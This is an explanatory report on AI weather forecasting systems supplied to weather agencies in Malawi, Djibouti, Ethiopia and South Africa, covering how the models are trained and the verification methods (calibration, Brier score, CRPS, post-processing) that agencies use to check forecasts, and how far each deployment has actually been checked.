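# AI weather forecasts and disaster warnings for agencies that cannot check them independently

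## How AI weather forecasts reach small weather agencies

A national weather agency measures a country's weather, forecasts it, and warns the public of storms, floods, heat and drought. Virtually every agency in the world builds its forecasts on data and model output from elsewhere, according to the *Hydromet Gap Report 2024* from the Alliance for Hydromet Development, a group of development banks, climate funds and UN bodies. The report's findings come from reviews of 20 agencies in poor countries and small island states.

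Some of the forecasts that small weather agencies receive now come from AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere. They run in minutes on modest hardware, and on many standard measures they perform better than the older physics-based models, which compute the weather from the equations of motion and heat. In this report, a provider is anyone who builds, adapts, hosts or donates such a system, and a recipient agency is the weather or flood service that uses it to issue forecasts and warnings. A recipient agency answers to its public for a forecast it did not make, and often it cannot find out how good that forecast is for the area it serves.

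### From observation to warning

A forecast starts with measurements. Satellites supply most of them, and ground stations, weather balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose physics-based forecasts are the usual benchmark, receives about 800 million observations a day. It makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). These measurements are scattered and uneven, so the centre combines them with a short forecast it made a few hours earlier. This step, called data assimilation, produces an *analysis*, which is one consistent estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe at a given moment. A model then predicts later weather from the analysis.

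Global centres publish worldwide forecasts, and regional centres turn these into guidance for their part of the world. In the Tropical Cyclone Programme of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, ten regional centres advise 89 national agencies. National forecasters weigh the guidance against local terrain and whatever local measurements they have, then decide whether to issue a warning. Disaster authorities and broadcasters pass the warning on, and people move their cattle, close schools or leave.

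Any of these links can fail by itself. Of the 20 agencies that the Alliance for Hydromet Development reviewed, 70% had no standard alerting procedure with the national authorities that issue alerts, and 35% ran their alerting service only in office hours, when a better forecast does little for a flood that arrives at night. The reviews date from 2023 and early 2024, and WMO cautioned in *Country Capacity Assessments* (2026) that their accuracy is "quickly running out", so the percentages show what kinds of problem occur more reliably than how common they are today.

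### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations of motion and heat to each box, one short time step after another, until it reaches the day being forecast. In ECMWF's version, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the boxes are about 9 km wide, and the model uses approximate formulas for anything smaller, such as a single thundercloud. According to *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), running a physics-based model takes roughly a thousand processors, compared with one graphics chip for an AI model. Countries without supercomputers had to rely on forecasts computed by others. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that, in some cases, one-day forecasts in low-income countries are worse than seven-day forecasts in high-income ones.

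An AI weather model has a very large number of adjustable weights in place of equations of motion. Its makers tune these weights on a record of past weather until the output resembles what came next. The record is usually a *reanalysis*, a gap-free reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The main one is ECMWF's ERA5, which goes back to 1940 on a 31 km grid. ERA5 has a daily rainfall figure for every grid point in the Sahel, including places where nobody was measuring. The figures for those places are mostly the physics-based model's estimates, and an AI model trained on ERA5 learns from them as if they were measurements. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, with a 14 km grid and expects the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

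*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trains its own AI model, the AIFS, in two phases. In the first, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, say midnight and 6 a.m., and computes a prediction for noon. The training program compares this prediction with the ERA5 data for noon and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error. It makes 260,000 such adjustments, each using 16 examples from 1979 to 2022. In the second phase, the model is trained on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 and forecasts up to three days ahead from its own earlier output.

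After training the weights stay fixed. If x(t) stands for the state of the atmosphere at time t, the finished model is a function f with

x(t + 6h) = f( x(t), x(t − 6h) ).

To make a forecast, the operator feeds the two latest analyses into the model, then feeds each result back in as the newest state. Each round covers six hours, so forty rounds give a ten-day forecast. A poor analysis over a region with few instruments spoils the forecast from the first step, and each round carries the errors forward.

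Models trained to minimise squared error produce forecasts that blur as they reach further ahead. Training penalises a model twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm that never came, so the model scores better by predicting weaker, smoother weather. Its output is a set of maps of variables such as temperature, wind, pressure and rain, with values about 25 to 30 km apart. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* that this is too coarse for the thunderstorms that bring much of Africa's rain. Agencies that can do so therefore apply *post-processing*, a statistical correction of the output towards local observations.

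### What is cheap and what is not

A trained AIFS model takes about two and a half minutes to produce a ten-day forecast on a single graphics chip. Training it took about three days on Leonardo, a European supercomputer. Training an earlier version, from February 2024, took about a week on 64 chips. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026), which describes a system in South Africa running on software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that forecasts for a whole country cost $1,430 to $1,730 a month, thousands of times less than a radar network. The comparison is odd because a forecast model takes no measurements, so it cannot do a radar's job of measuring falling rain.

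Measuring the weather is still the main cost. An AI forecast starts from an analysis, which requires some 90 satellite instruments, the surface network and a supercomputer to combine their data. Nath and colleagues call computing and observations complements, and cite growing evidence that AI models lose skill at least as steeply as physics-based ones when there are fewer observations. ECMWF is experimenting with a model that learns and forecasts directly from observations. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that a prototype runs daily. The model still needs observations, but it doesn't need a reanalysis to train on or an analysis to start from.

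### Checking a forecast

ECMWF's *Behind every forecast* (2026) notes that, after a forecast is issued, observations also show what the weather did. Comparing past forecasts with what happened is called *verification*. A town where it rains on 30 out of 100 days in the rainy season can illustrate most of the terms used in verification.

The simplest forecast for this town is a 30% chance of rain every day of the season. This kind of forecast, called *climatology*, repeats the usual frequency of rain for the place and time of year. Anyone with an old rainfall record can produce it, so a model is useful only if its forecasts are more accurate.

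A forecasting centre runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same day from slightly different starting conditions, to show the range of possible outcomes. If 35 out of 50 runs bring rain to the town tomorrow, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 70%. Suppose that over 100 days the ensemble gives a 70% chance on 20 days and a 20% chance on the other 80. If it rains on 14 of the 20 days and 16 of the 80, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, which is called *calibration*. A single dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't show whether the ensemble is calibrated, because about three in ten such days should be dry even if it is.

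Climatology is also perfectly calibrated here, because it gave a 30% chance of rain and it rained on 30 days. But it does not help a farmer choose which day to spray, while the ensemble identifies 20 days when rain is much more likely. A good forecast has to be well calibrated and also tell wet days from dry ones, so Nath and colleagues score the two separately. Post-processing can correct part of the calibration error, but it cannot do much for a model that fails to tell wet days from dry ones. It also requires past forecasts and matching local observations, which small agencies tend to be short of.

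The stock of past forecasts also has to cover a long period. When Lang and colleagues compared the AIFS with GraphCast, an AI model from Google, over the year 2022, the two models took turns doing better for several weeks at a time. An agency that tried both for a month could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Who the providers are

ECMWF, a public centre, builds models for its member states and publishes forecasts under an open data policy. Foreign weather services are also providers, and China's are among the most active. *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that when Tropical Cyclone Maila approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026, forecasters there used a Chinese cloud platform with satellite images, a physics-based forecast and output from the AI model Fengqing. *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (China Daily, 2026)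 reports that Shanghai's weather service is supplying its warning system, MAZU, to dozens of developing countries. The Chinese state owns both outlets, and their reports are better evidence that the systems are in use than that they work well.

Technology companies such as Google, Huawei and NVIDIA have built their own models, relying largely on publicly funded data. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) traces the training data to decades of government spending on observing networks and data exchange. Start-ups mostly work closer to the end user. Dozens are testing chatbots that give farmers advice based on weather forecasts, according to the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, which also reports that in some countries the number of parallel forecasts and warnings already confuses people and reduces their trust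 in all of them.

*Donor programmes* pay for systems that others build. In Malawi, the Climate Risk and Early Warning Systems initiative funds a pilot that combines a Norwegian model with ECMWF software (WMO, 2025). When several organisations are involved, it is harder for an agency to tell which one to ask for what. A donor can attach conditions to a grant but cannot rerun the model, and a company that can rerun it may have no duty to the agency.

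### Why a recipient agency may be unable to check

An agency may lack observations, an archive of past forecasts, staff and computing, access to the model, or enough weather events to judge the forecasts by. People tend to group these together as "capacity", but money spent on one can leave the others unchanged.

If a valley floods and the nearest working rain gauge is two valleys away, nobody can tell whether a forecast of 60 mm of rain was right. Checking forecasts there requires instruments and the means to keep them running, which a better AI model would not provide. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology visited six Pacific agencies and found broken equipment and shortages of spare parts, travel money and technicians. It looked at joint purchasing, calibration and training for the region.

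An agency with excellent gauges still cannot check past forecasts if nobody saved them. In the Alliance for Hydromet Development's reviews, 60% of agencies had no central, automated system for storing data. For the older ensembles, an agency can use TIGGE, a shared archive of 20 years of forecasts from 13 global centres (ECMWF, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026). A newly released AI model has no such archive, but its provider can create one by producing *hindcasts*, forecasts made after the fact for past dates with only the data available at the time. However, the AIFS was trained on the years up to 2022, so a hindcast of a 2019 flood would test it on weather from its training data. Nath and colleagues faced this problem and accepted some overlap between training and evaluation years in order to have more years to evaluate.

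Some agencies have both gauge records and old forecasts but lack the time, training or computers to compare them. Only 10% of the reviewed agencies did even limited verification of the models they ran themselves, and 30% had internet connections slower than 10 megabits a second, which makes downloading large forecast archives impractical. Another rain gauge would not solve this problem and would need maintenance. A trained person with working tools would help, as would a neighbouring agency that took on the processing. The Alliance for Hydromet Development recommends the latter arrangement for correcting model output.

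An agency's access to a model depends on what the provider permits. Forecasters who only see maps on a provider's website can check each day's forecast against the weather that followed, but they cannot rerun last year's cyclone to see what the current version would have predicted. They can do this with ECMWF's portable package, which anyone may download and use to run open models from open data, according to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026). If a provider keeps its model closed, the agency needs an agreement that gives it either a copy of the model or hindcasts on request. Jean and colleagues want AI systems from companies and universities to enter WMO's forecasting network on the basis of openness, transparency and traceability.

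The shortage of severe events is the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. A river that floods badly once in 20 years will have about two such floods in 40 years of records. If a model predicted one and missed the other, it could be very good or nearly worthless, and better measurements or analysis for that river would not settle which. The only way to get more cases is to pool them across places. Lang and colleagues did this with the tropical cyclones of 2022 and 2023 and found that the AIFS located storms more accurately than the IFS but made them too weak on average. A single island agency would have needed decades to record enough storms to learn this, and it would still need to consider whether an average over many coasts applies to its own.

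## What has been deployed and how it was checked

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the weather services of Malawi, Djibouti and Ethiopia received AI forecasting systems from abroad, and a private lab in Cape Town began sending AI forecasts directly to South Africans' phones. Malawi's forecasters and their Norwegian partners have compared their system with other forecasts and the weather that followed, and published some of the faults they found. Public information about the other systems mostly covers their features, speed and cost.

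### Malawi

Malawi's weather service, the Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services (DCCMS), had a forecasting model before AI was introduced. It runs COSMO, a physics-based model with a 7 km grid, twice a day, according to DCCMS's *Weather and Climate Forecast for Malawi*. When Cyclone Jude hit southern Malawi on 11 March 2025, a power shortage stopped the agency from running COSMO.

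The AI pilot began the next month. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) supplied the AI weather model, Bris, and ECMWF supplied Forecast-in-a-Box, the portable package that fetches the starting data, runs the model and draws the maps. DCCMS runs the system itself. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) credits the quick start to a partnership between the two weather services that dates from 2019.

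The funder's plan, CREWS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025), budgeted $250,000. It allotted $150,000 to MET Norway, mostly for 1,751 hours of staff time, $67,500 to DCCMS, including $18,000 for computers and software, and $32,500 to WMO as an administration fee. Most of the money was for people to adapt the model, install it and train the staff.

MET Norway built Bris for Norway, so the model had to be adapted for Malawi. *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box* (Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues) describes two stages of training. The developers first trained the model on 43 years of global ERA5 data. They then trained it on three and a half years of data from the IFS and from MEPS, the physics-based model that Nordic weather services run for their own region. This second stage used a grid that is fine over one area and coarse elsewhere. For Malawi, the team moved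 the fine part of the grid and fed the model global data converted to the finer spacing. Bris had therefore learned about small-scale weather mostly from Scandinavian mountains and coasts, and what it learned there might not carry over to tropical thunderstorms around Lake Malawi.

The adapted model produces a ten-day forecast in two minutes on part of a data-centre chip, eight minutes on a small NVIDIA desktop and 19 minutes on a Mac Studio. A desktop computer is easier to keep running on a generator than a room of servers, which would have been useful during Jude. The agency would still have needed an internet connection, because each forecast starts from an analysis downloaded from ECMWF.

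Under CREWS's plan, DCCMS and MET Norway would run the AI model alongside a conventional one in June and July 2025 and save both sets of forecasts. In August and September they would verify the AI forecasts, using statistics and the forecasters' own judgement, and write an evaluation report. In October they would present the results to WMO's congress. Malawi gets most of its rain between November and April, so the comparison fell in the dry months, when a model that always forecast no rain would be right almost every day.

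In *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, Lucy Mtilatila and Roar Skålin reported that, in the first results, the Malawian version of Bris was comparable to both of ECMWF's models, the IFS and the AIFS. They added that it seemed to forecast normal conditions well but needed to improve on extremes. Mtilatila directs DCCMS and Skålin directs MET Norway, so this assessment came from the two agencies running the trial.

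It is reasonable to expect a new model to be comparable to the IFS, but that standard is relative. Global models do poorly in parts of the tropics, so a model could match the IFS in Malawi and still miss many of the storms that a warning service exists to warn about. Average scores also mostly reflect ordinary days, which far outnumber dangerous ones, so the second half of the verdict, about extremes, matters more for warnings.

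The team has checked forecasts of extreme weather by looking at individual cases. Jude struck before the pilot began, so the forecasts of it were hindcasts. Østvand and colleagues found that a newer, ensemble version of Bris seemed to capture the cyclone's rain better. The model did less well on a spell of heavy rain in December 2025. It spread the rain over too wide an area, and its winds may have been too weak. It also forecast temperature less well than the team had first thought. The error in the rain forecast would harm a warning most, because it would put too many districts on alert and understate the rain in the worst-hit one.

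Two cases can be enough to reveal a fault, but they are too few to estimate how often it occurs. Like Mtilatila and Skålin before them, Østvand and colleagues concluded that the model needed "more systematic evaluation". They also planned to improve evaluation routines and train the model further on local data. They reported the faults in public slides while the project was still looking for support.

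The system has run at DCCMS since February 2026, using the ensemble version with only one member, so forecasters cannot get a probability from it. Running more members is difficult partly because of the computing time. If one run takes eight minutes on the NVIDIA desktop, fifty runs in a row would take almost seven hours.

The funded project ended in June 2026. In July, DCCMS was still testing and validating the AI forecasts alongside conventional models, with particular attention to heavy rain, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026). WMO's descriptions of the project's results differ slightly. The project page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project*, lists training, forecasters' feedback and a roadmap for other countries under "achievements", but improved accuracy under "expected outcomes". The factsheet, *CREWS Artificial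 Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project*, lists improved accuracy among the outputs but gives no figure. Another agency deciding whether to adopt the system could reasonably conclude from the factsheet that someone had measured an improvement.

ECMWF reported on 19 November 2026 that it had completely redesigned Forecast-in-a-Box during the year and that DCCMS could now run a variant of Bris tuned for Africa. Lene Østvand, who manages the project at MET Norway, called the model "good enough for this pilot", and Mtilatila looked forward to making it operational. The tuning may well have fixed some of the faults from December 2025. To find out, someone has to run the new version on that month and on Jude, and then on a whole rainy season.

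Malawi will also need more measurements to compare the forecasts with. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility, a UN fund for weather stations, is paying to repair four surface stations there and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years. It is spending $3.8 million, about fifteen times the budget of the AI pilot.

### MAZU in Djibouti and Ethiopia

On 26 July 2025, at an AI conference in Shanghai, the China Meteorological Administration donated a system called MAZU-Urban to Djibouti and Mongolia. WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, was present, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). The Shanghai Meteorological Service had developed the system with several research institutes, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

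MAZU-Urban produces written guidance and bulletins as well as weather forecasts. In slides for WMO members, the China Meteorological Administration (2025) lists measurements from more than 6,000 stations, images from China's Fengyun satellites, a global AI weather model and a regional one for Africa. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes guidance on preparing for disasters. Another tool searches for reports of damage and drafts bulletins, which staff can post to social media with one click. Each part needs its own test. Rain gauges can show whether the rainfall forecast was right, but someone also has to compare the generated text with the forecast behind it, because a language model can turn a correct forecast into a wrong instruction by changing a place name or a number.

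The same slides state that 35 WMO members "tested and evaluated our work". This is the closest thing to a claim of outside testing, but its meaning is unclear. *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* (Gong, 2025) gives the same number for the countries and regions that had piloted the system since January 2025. The agencies may only have tried the software and sent comments, which helps a developer improve a dashboard but doesn't measure how often forecast gales occur. The slides also report that 72% of the members consulted mentioned technical gaps such as too few staff, inadequate monitoring and forecasting, and a lack of training. Agencies with these gaps would find it hard to evaluate a forecasting system.

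Djibouti's version serves the port of Doraleh, where heat, sudden gusts and short bursts of heavy rain interrupt work. The Shanghai service and Djibouti's National Meteorological Agency signed the handover on 18 December 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *MAZU in the Red Sea* (2026). The system uses Fengyun satellite images, observations exchanged internationally and the AI model Fengqing. It sends graded warnings to port managers and crews up to 24 hours ahead.

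The Chinese team set Djibouti's thresholds for heat and wind warnings using China's grading standards as a reference. Thresholds need to be checked as carefully as forecasts. Summer afternoons in Djibouti regularly pass 40°C, so a heat threshold that suited Shanghai would keep the port under a warning for most of the season, and dockworkers would learn to ignore it. Xinhua Silk Road describes the thresholds as localised but doesn't give their values or the data behind them.

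"Up to 24 hours in advance" describes only how early warnings can come. To judge how good the warnings are, the port would need to know how many gale warnings the system issued, how many were followed by gales, and how many gales came without a warning. This is one of the easier checks for a small agency. A port that stops its cranes in high wind probably has a log of the stoppages, and one person could compare that log with a list of the warnings in a few days.

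Djibouti received an upgraded system on 17 July 2026, seven months after the handover. The China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026) announces a 3 km grid in place of a 9 km one, three-day forecasts updated every six hours, and a compact terminal that takes measurements and issues alerts. A finer grid adds detail to the maps, but that detail can be wrong. The announcement gives no count of hits or false alarms, although seven months of warnings would have allowed at least a first one. The head of Djibouti's agency, Mohamed Ismail Nour, praised the system's accuracy in Xinhua's *China's AI-driven MAZU platform boosts Africa's weather forecasting amid climate change* (2026). China Daily reported that engineers were concentrating on the system's geographic accuracy, which they need to send alerts to individual neighbourhoods.

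The new terminals may be the most useful part of the upgrade for anyone who wants to check the forecasts, because they add measurements in a country that has few. Djibouti's agency would benefit from keeping the readings itself and placing its own instruments next to some of the terminals, because otherwise the only evidence about the forecasts would come from their supplier.

Ethiopia is at an earlier stage. UNDP's *Strengthening Ethiopia's Early Warning Systems* (2026) described the country's version of MAZU as "jointly developed" and said installation was expected early in the year. By July the China Meteorological Administration had installed the system at the Ethiopian Meteorological Institute and trained the staff, but the institute was only starting to use it for forecasts, according to its deputy director general in Xinhua's *AI cooperation with China boosts Ethiopia's meteorological,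 early warning systems, official says* (2026). There can't have been much of a forecast record to verify by then.

The institute is better able to build one than most recipients because it operates more than 1,400 conventional stations and 550 automatic ones. UNDP warns of gaps in the stations' maintenance, calibration and data transmission, but even a well-maintained tenth of the network would be enough to usefully compare MAZU's rainfall forecasts with those the institute already uses.

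Web searches in English and Chinese found no published verification of MAZU's forecasts for either country. The forecasts may still be good, and the China Meteorological Administration may have unreleased results. But without published results, the more than 40 weather agencies that China Daily counts as users have to trust that the system is accurate or measure its accuracy themselves. Hussen Seid Endris, who heads the climate prediction unit at East Africa's regional climate centre, welcomed MAZU in Xinhua's *China's AI-powered MAZU platform offers timely boost to Africa's climate resilience* (2026), but said of AI forecasting in general that "human expertise and scientific verification remain essential".

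### A WhatsApp service in South Africa

In January 2026, floods killed between 200 and 300 people in southern Africa. The South African Weather Service had issued a red level 10 warning, its highest, before the worst of the rain. Oness Ndlovu of the Dimension Research Lab in Cape Town concluded that the forecast had been good and that the failure was in getting people to act on it. In February, the lab responded by starting a free forecasting service on WhatsApp, which sends forecasts directly to the public without going through a weather agency.

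Every six hours, a rented computer in the United States runs Atlas, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, starting from the American weather service's analysis. The output covers 15 days on a grid of about 28 km. When someone sends a question, the service looks up the nearest grid points and turns the numbers into a conversational reply. In an example from *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap*, Ndlovu's paper about the service, a user asks whether it is safe to visit Kruger National Park next week, and the reply advises waiting until Friday because the flood risk is high.

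The service infers flood risk from a 28 km weather model, using forecast rain, moisture in the air above a threshold of 50 mm, and pressure and wind patterns. Whether a river floods also depends on the soil, the terrain and the water already upstream. The paper describes the service's method as sufficient for choosing between evacuating and carrying on as normal, but it reports no test of the 50 mm threshold or the flood advice against any past flood.

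The evidence given for the service's accuracy comes from other models' results. According to the paper, Google's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 99.7% of the variables tested in the lower atmosphere. GenCast, a later Google model that produces ensembles, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of targets. NVIDIA's Atlas beats GenCast on "key industry benchmarks". The paper concludes that the service "inherits a model lineage" that has surpassed the systems weather agencies rely on.

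These results are good reasons to try Atlas in South Africa, but they have several weaknesses as evidence that the service is accurate there. Atlas is a separate model from another company, so GraphCast's and GenCast's scores don't apply to it. The percentages count the targets on which a model beat its rival, so they don't show by how much or where. A model can lead on nearly every global average and still do worse than its rival over Limpopo. None of the benchmarks covered the American starting data, the flood rule or the language model that the service adds.

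There is also direct evidence that benchmarks of this kind can understate a model's errors. *MAUSAM* (2025) tested seven AI systems, including GraphCast and GenCast, on the South Asian monsoon, using weather stations, rain gauges and satellite images. Forecast errors were up to 15–45% larger against these observations than against reanalysis. Part of such a gap is unavoidable, since a gauge measures a single point and the model predicts an average over a large grid box. The gap could be larger or smaller in South Africa, which has different weather and a different observing network, and measuring it would require a comparison with South African stations.

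The paper reports tests of the software only. The system answers a query in under 200 milliseconds, and the starting data take 96 seconds to move between cloud providers. The monthly cost estimate covers computers and storage but not staff, the largest item in Malawi's budget, or WhatsApp's message fees, which Ndlovu says operators should budget for separately. Ndlovu leaves validation against local observation networks to future work, and accepts that balancing false alarms against missed events requires a partnership with the local weather agency.

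Much of that work could begin now, because the service already writes every forecast to a database, and the paper mentions verification as one possible use of it. The forecasts take up about 16 gigabytes a day, but South Africa covers fewer than one in 500 of the grid points, so the lab could keep the national part for years at little cost. South Africa also has a weather service with radars and a long record of its own, so a local check would probably be easier there than in the other places in this section.

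It matters who makes that check, because the service gives people a second source of advice about danger. If people read on WhatsApp that a trip is safe while the national agency has a red warning in force, some will believe the WhatsApp message. Mtilatila and Skålin drew a similar lesson in Malawi and called for regulations, policies and standards to limit the number of competing sources of warnings. Ndlovu describes the service as a complement to national agencies. A simple way to make it one would be to show any official warning first and withhold the service's own advice until the warning ends.

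### Forecasts for the next few hours

In June 2026 the African Union Commission announced a continent-wide facility for *nowcasting*, or predicting the weather over the next six hours. Gadget's *Nowcasting sharpens weather forecasting* (2026) describes a network of regional centres that will use Europe's newest weather satellites and send their nowcasts to national agencies. The EU is funding the facility, and ECMWF and EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, are helping to set it up. The announcement mentions neither an AI model nor any test results, so it is relevant here mainly as a sign of where the next systems may go.

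Nowcasts are easier to check than ten-day forecasts in that the outcome is known by the evening and a stormy season provides many cases. Satellites can show whether a storm followed the predicted path, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the streets flooded, so forecasters need someone on the ground to check.

WISER EWSA, a nowcasting project with the weather services of Mozambique, South Africa and Zambia, collected reports from about 120 observers in flood-prone urban communities. They sent text, photographs and videos through online forms and WhatsApp groups during a trial in which forecasters covered 74 weather events. The method is cheap and works where there are no gauges. Its main risk is that people report a flooded road more readily than a dry afternoon, which would hide false alarms. Organisers therefore have to ask for a report after every nowcast, whether or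 not bad weather followed. The day after each alert, the South African WhatsApp service could also ask its users what happened.

### Who checked what

| System | Supplier | Who runs it | Checks on local forecasts | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bris in Forecast-in-a-Box, Malawi | MET Norway and ECMWF | DCCMS | DCCMS and MET Norway compare it with conventional models and have studied Cyclone Jude and the rain of December 2025 | Early verdict of "comparable" to the IFS; faults in rain, wind and temperature; validation still under way in July 2026 |
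| MAZU, Djibouti | China Meteorological Administration and Shanghai Meteorological Service | Djibouti's National Meteorological Agency | No public record of any | Officials' praise, no scores |
| MAZU, Ethiopia | China Meteorological Administration | Ethiopian Meteorological Institute | No public record of any; use was only starting in July 2026 | None |
| WhatsApp service, South Africa | Dimension Research Lab, using NVIDIA's Atlas | The lab and its partner Imvula Labs | None; Ndlovu tested speed and cost | Global benchmark results for GraphCast, GenCast and Atlas |
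| African nowcasting facility | African Union Commission, EUMETSAT and ECMWF | Regional centres, once they open | None announced | None |

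## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

The Ethiopian Meteorological Institute had another partly AI-based system before MAZU arrived. Forecasters there and in Kenya use it every day to estimate the chance of rain up to a week ahead. It has a much fuller public record than any system in the table above, because Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2026) scored its probabilities over two separate years in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*.

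### How to score a probability

In the imaginary town described earlier, the ensemble gave a 70% chance of rain on 20 days and 20% on the other 80, and its forecasts were calibrated. They were also *sharper* than climatology's constant 30%, meaning that on the whole they were closer to 0 or 100%. Anyone can make forecasts sharper by exaggerating, so sharpness is useful only if the forecasts stay calibrated. Rounding these forecasts to 100% and 0% would have made them as sharp as possible, but wrong on 22 of the 100 days.

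The *Brier score* penalises both vagueness and exaggeration. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the weather and equals climatology's score. Discrimination is the credit for telling wet days from dry ones, and miscalibration is the penalty for giving them the wrong probabilities. The town's three forecasts compare as follows.

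| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology, 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble, 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Exaggerated ensemble, 100% or 0% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The exaggerated ensemble scores worse than climatology even though it picks out the same 20 days as the calibrated one. Someone with a record of its past forecasts could turn it into a good forecast by replacing 100% with 70% and 0% with 20%. A raw forecast that scores worse than climatology may therefore still contain useful information.

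Weather services also commonly use the ROC curve, which plots the share of events caught against the share of dry days with a false alarm. The curve measures only discrimination, so it would be the same for the calibrated and the exaggerated ensemble, and an agency that relied on it would not notice the exaggeration.

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Some scores that look just as reasonable are not proper. If the score used the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) instead of the squared difference, the best forecast for a true chance of 30% would be 0%. A provider who tuned a model on that score would get one that gave no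 warning of events with less than a 50% chance.

Rain also comes in amounts, and for these the usual score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the stated probability that rainfall will be x mm or less, and y the amount that fell:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1{x ≥ y} )² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score for "x mm or less" over every possible x, so the result is in millimetres. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of no rain and a 50% chance of 10 mm. Its CRPS is 2.5 mm whichever happens. A single forecast of 5 mm would score 5 mm in both cases, because the CRPS of a single forecast is the size of its error. Single forecasts and ensembles can therefore be compared on the same scale.

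The average CRPS splits in the same way as the Brier score. The evaluator scores two more forecasts on the same days: climatology, and the original forecast after recalibration against the outcomes. Then

miscalibration = CRPS of the original − CRPS of the recalibrated forecast

discrimination = CRPS of climatology − CRPS of the recalibrated forecast

uncertainty = CRPS of climatology

and the original's CRPS is again miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues leave this split for future work, so their results show how much the East African forecasts improved but not how much of the improvement was in calibration.

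### Correcting forecasts with past errors

The East African study compared three kinds of post-processing. The simplest, *quantile mapping*, adjusts forecasts so that each amount of rain is forecast as often as it is measured. If a model forecasts about 4 mm an hour as rarely as instruments measure 6 mm an hour, the method changes every forecast of 4 mm to 6 mm. This corrects the long-run mix of light and heavy rain, but on some days when the model forecasts 4 mm, it hardly rains at all.

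*Isotonic distributional regression* (IDR) produces a range of outcomes with probabilities. It assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given amount. Suppose an agency wants to know the chance of more than 10 mm of rain. In its past data, more than 10 mm fell after two of ten forecasts of 5 mm, one of ten forecasts of 8 mm and five of ten forecasts of 15 mm. These frequencies are 20%, 10% and 50%, so the first two violate the assumption. IDR merges those two groups, which gives 3 out of 20, or 15%, for both, and leaves the 50% unchanged. Repeating this for every amount gives a full set of probabilities, and no other set that satisfies the assumption has a lower CRPS on the past data.

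IDR can turn a single forecast from a model like GraphCast into probabilities. But IDR treats each place separately, so it can't give the probability that two neighbouring valleys will get heavy rain on the same day. For a river forecast, an agency could instead apply IDR to the average rainfall over the basin.

The third method, and the one in daily use, is a *conditional generative adversarial network* (cGAN), which consists of two neural networks trained together. The first produces rainfall maps from a weather forecast and a set of random numbers, and the second scores how closely those maps resemble real ones. Training adjusts both networks, so the maps must become more realistic to keep scoring well. After training, only the first network is needed, and each new set of random numbers gives another possible map, which serves as one member of an ensemble.

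In Cooper and colleagues' version, the network receives the terrain height and the average and spread of the IFS's 50 runs for rain, cloud, wind, moisture and other variables. The physics-based model still predicts the atmosphere, and the AI corrects its rainfall forecast. Training takes one to three days on a single data-centre chip. A standard desktop computer without a graphics chip can then produce 1,000 maps for each of seven lead times in under half an hour. Because each map shows rain across the whole region, the maps should suit flood forecasting better than IDR's separate probabilities, but the team has not tested this.

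### The system in Kenya and Ethiopia

The project began in 2023 with support from Google.org, according to *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for Anticipatory Action*, from the World Food Programme (WFP). WFP and Oxford University worked with the national weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia and with ICPAC, East Africa's regional climate centre. Kenya's service was already running a physics-based model on a 4 km grid and Ethiopia's was running one on a 10 km grid, but each model produced a single forecast with no probabilities.

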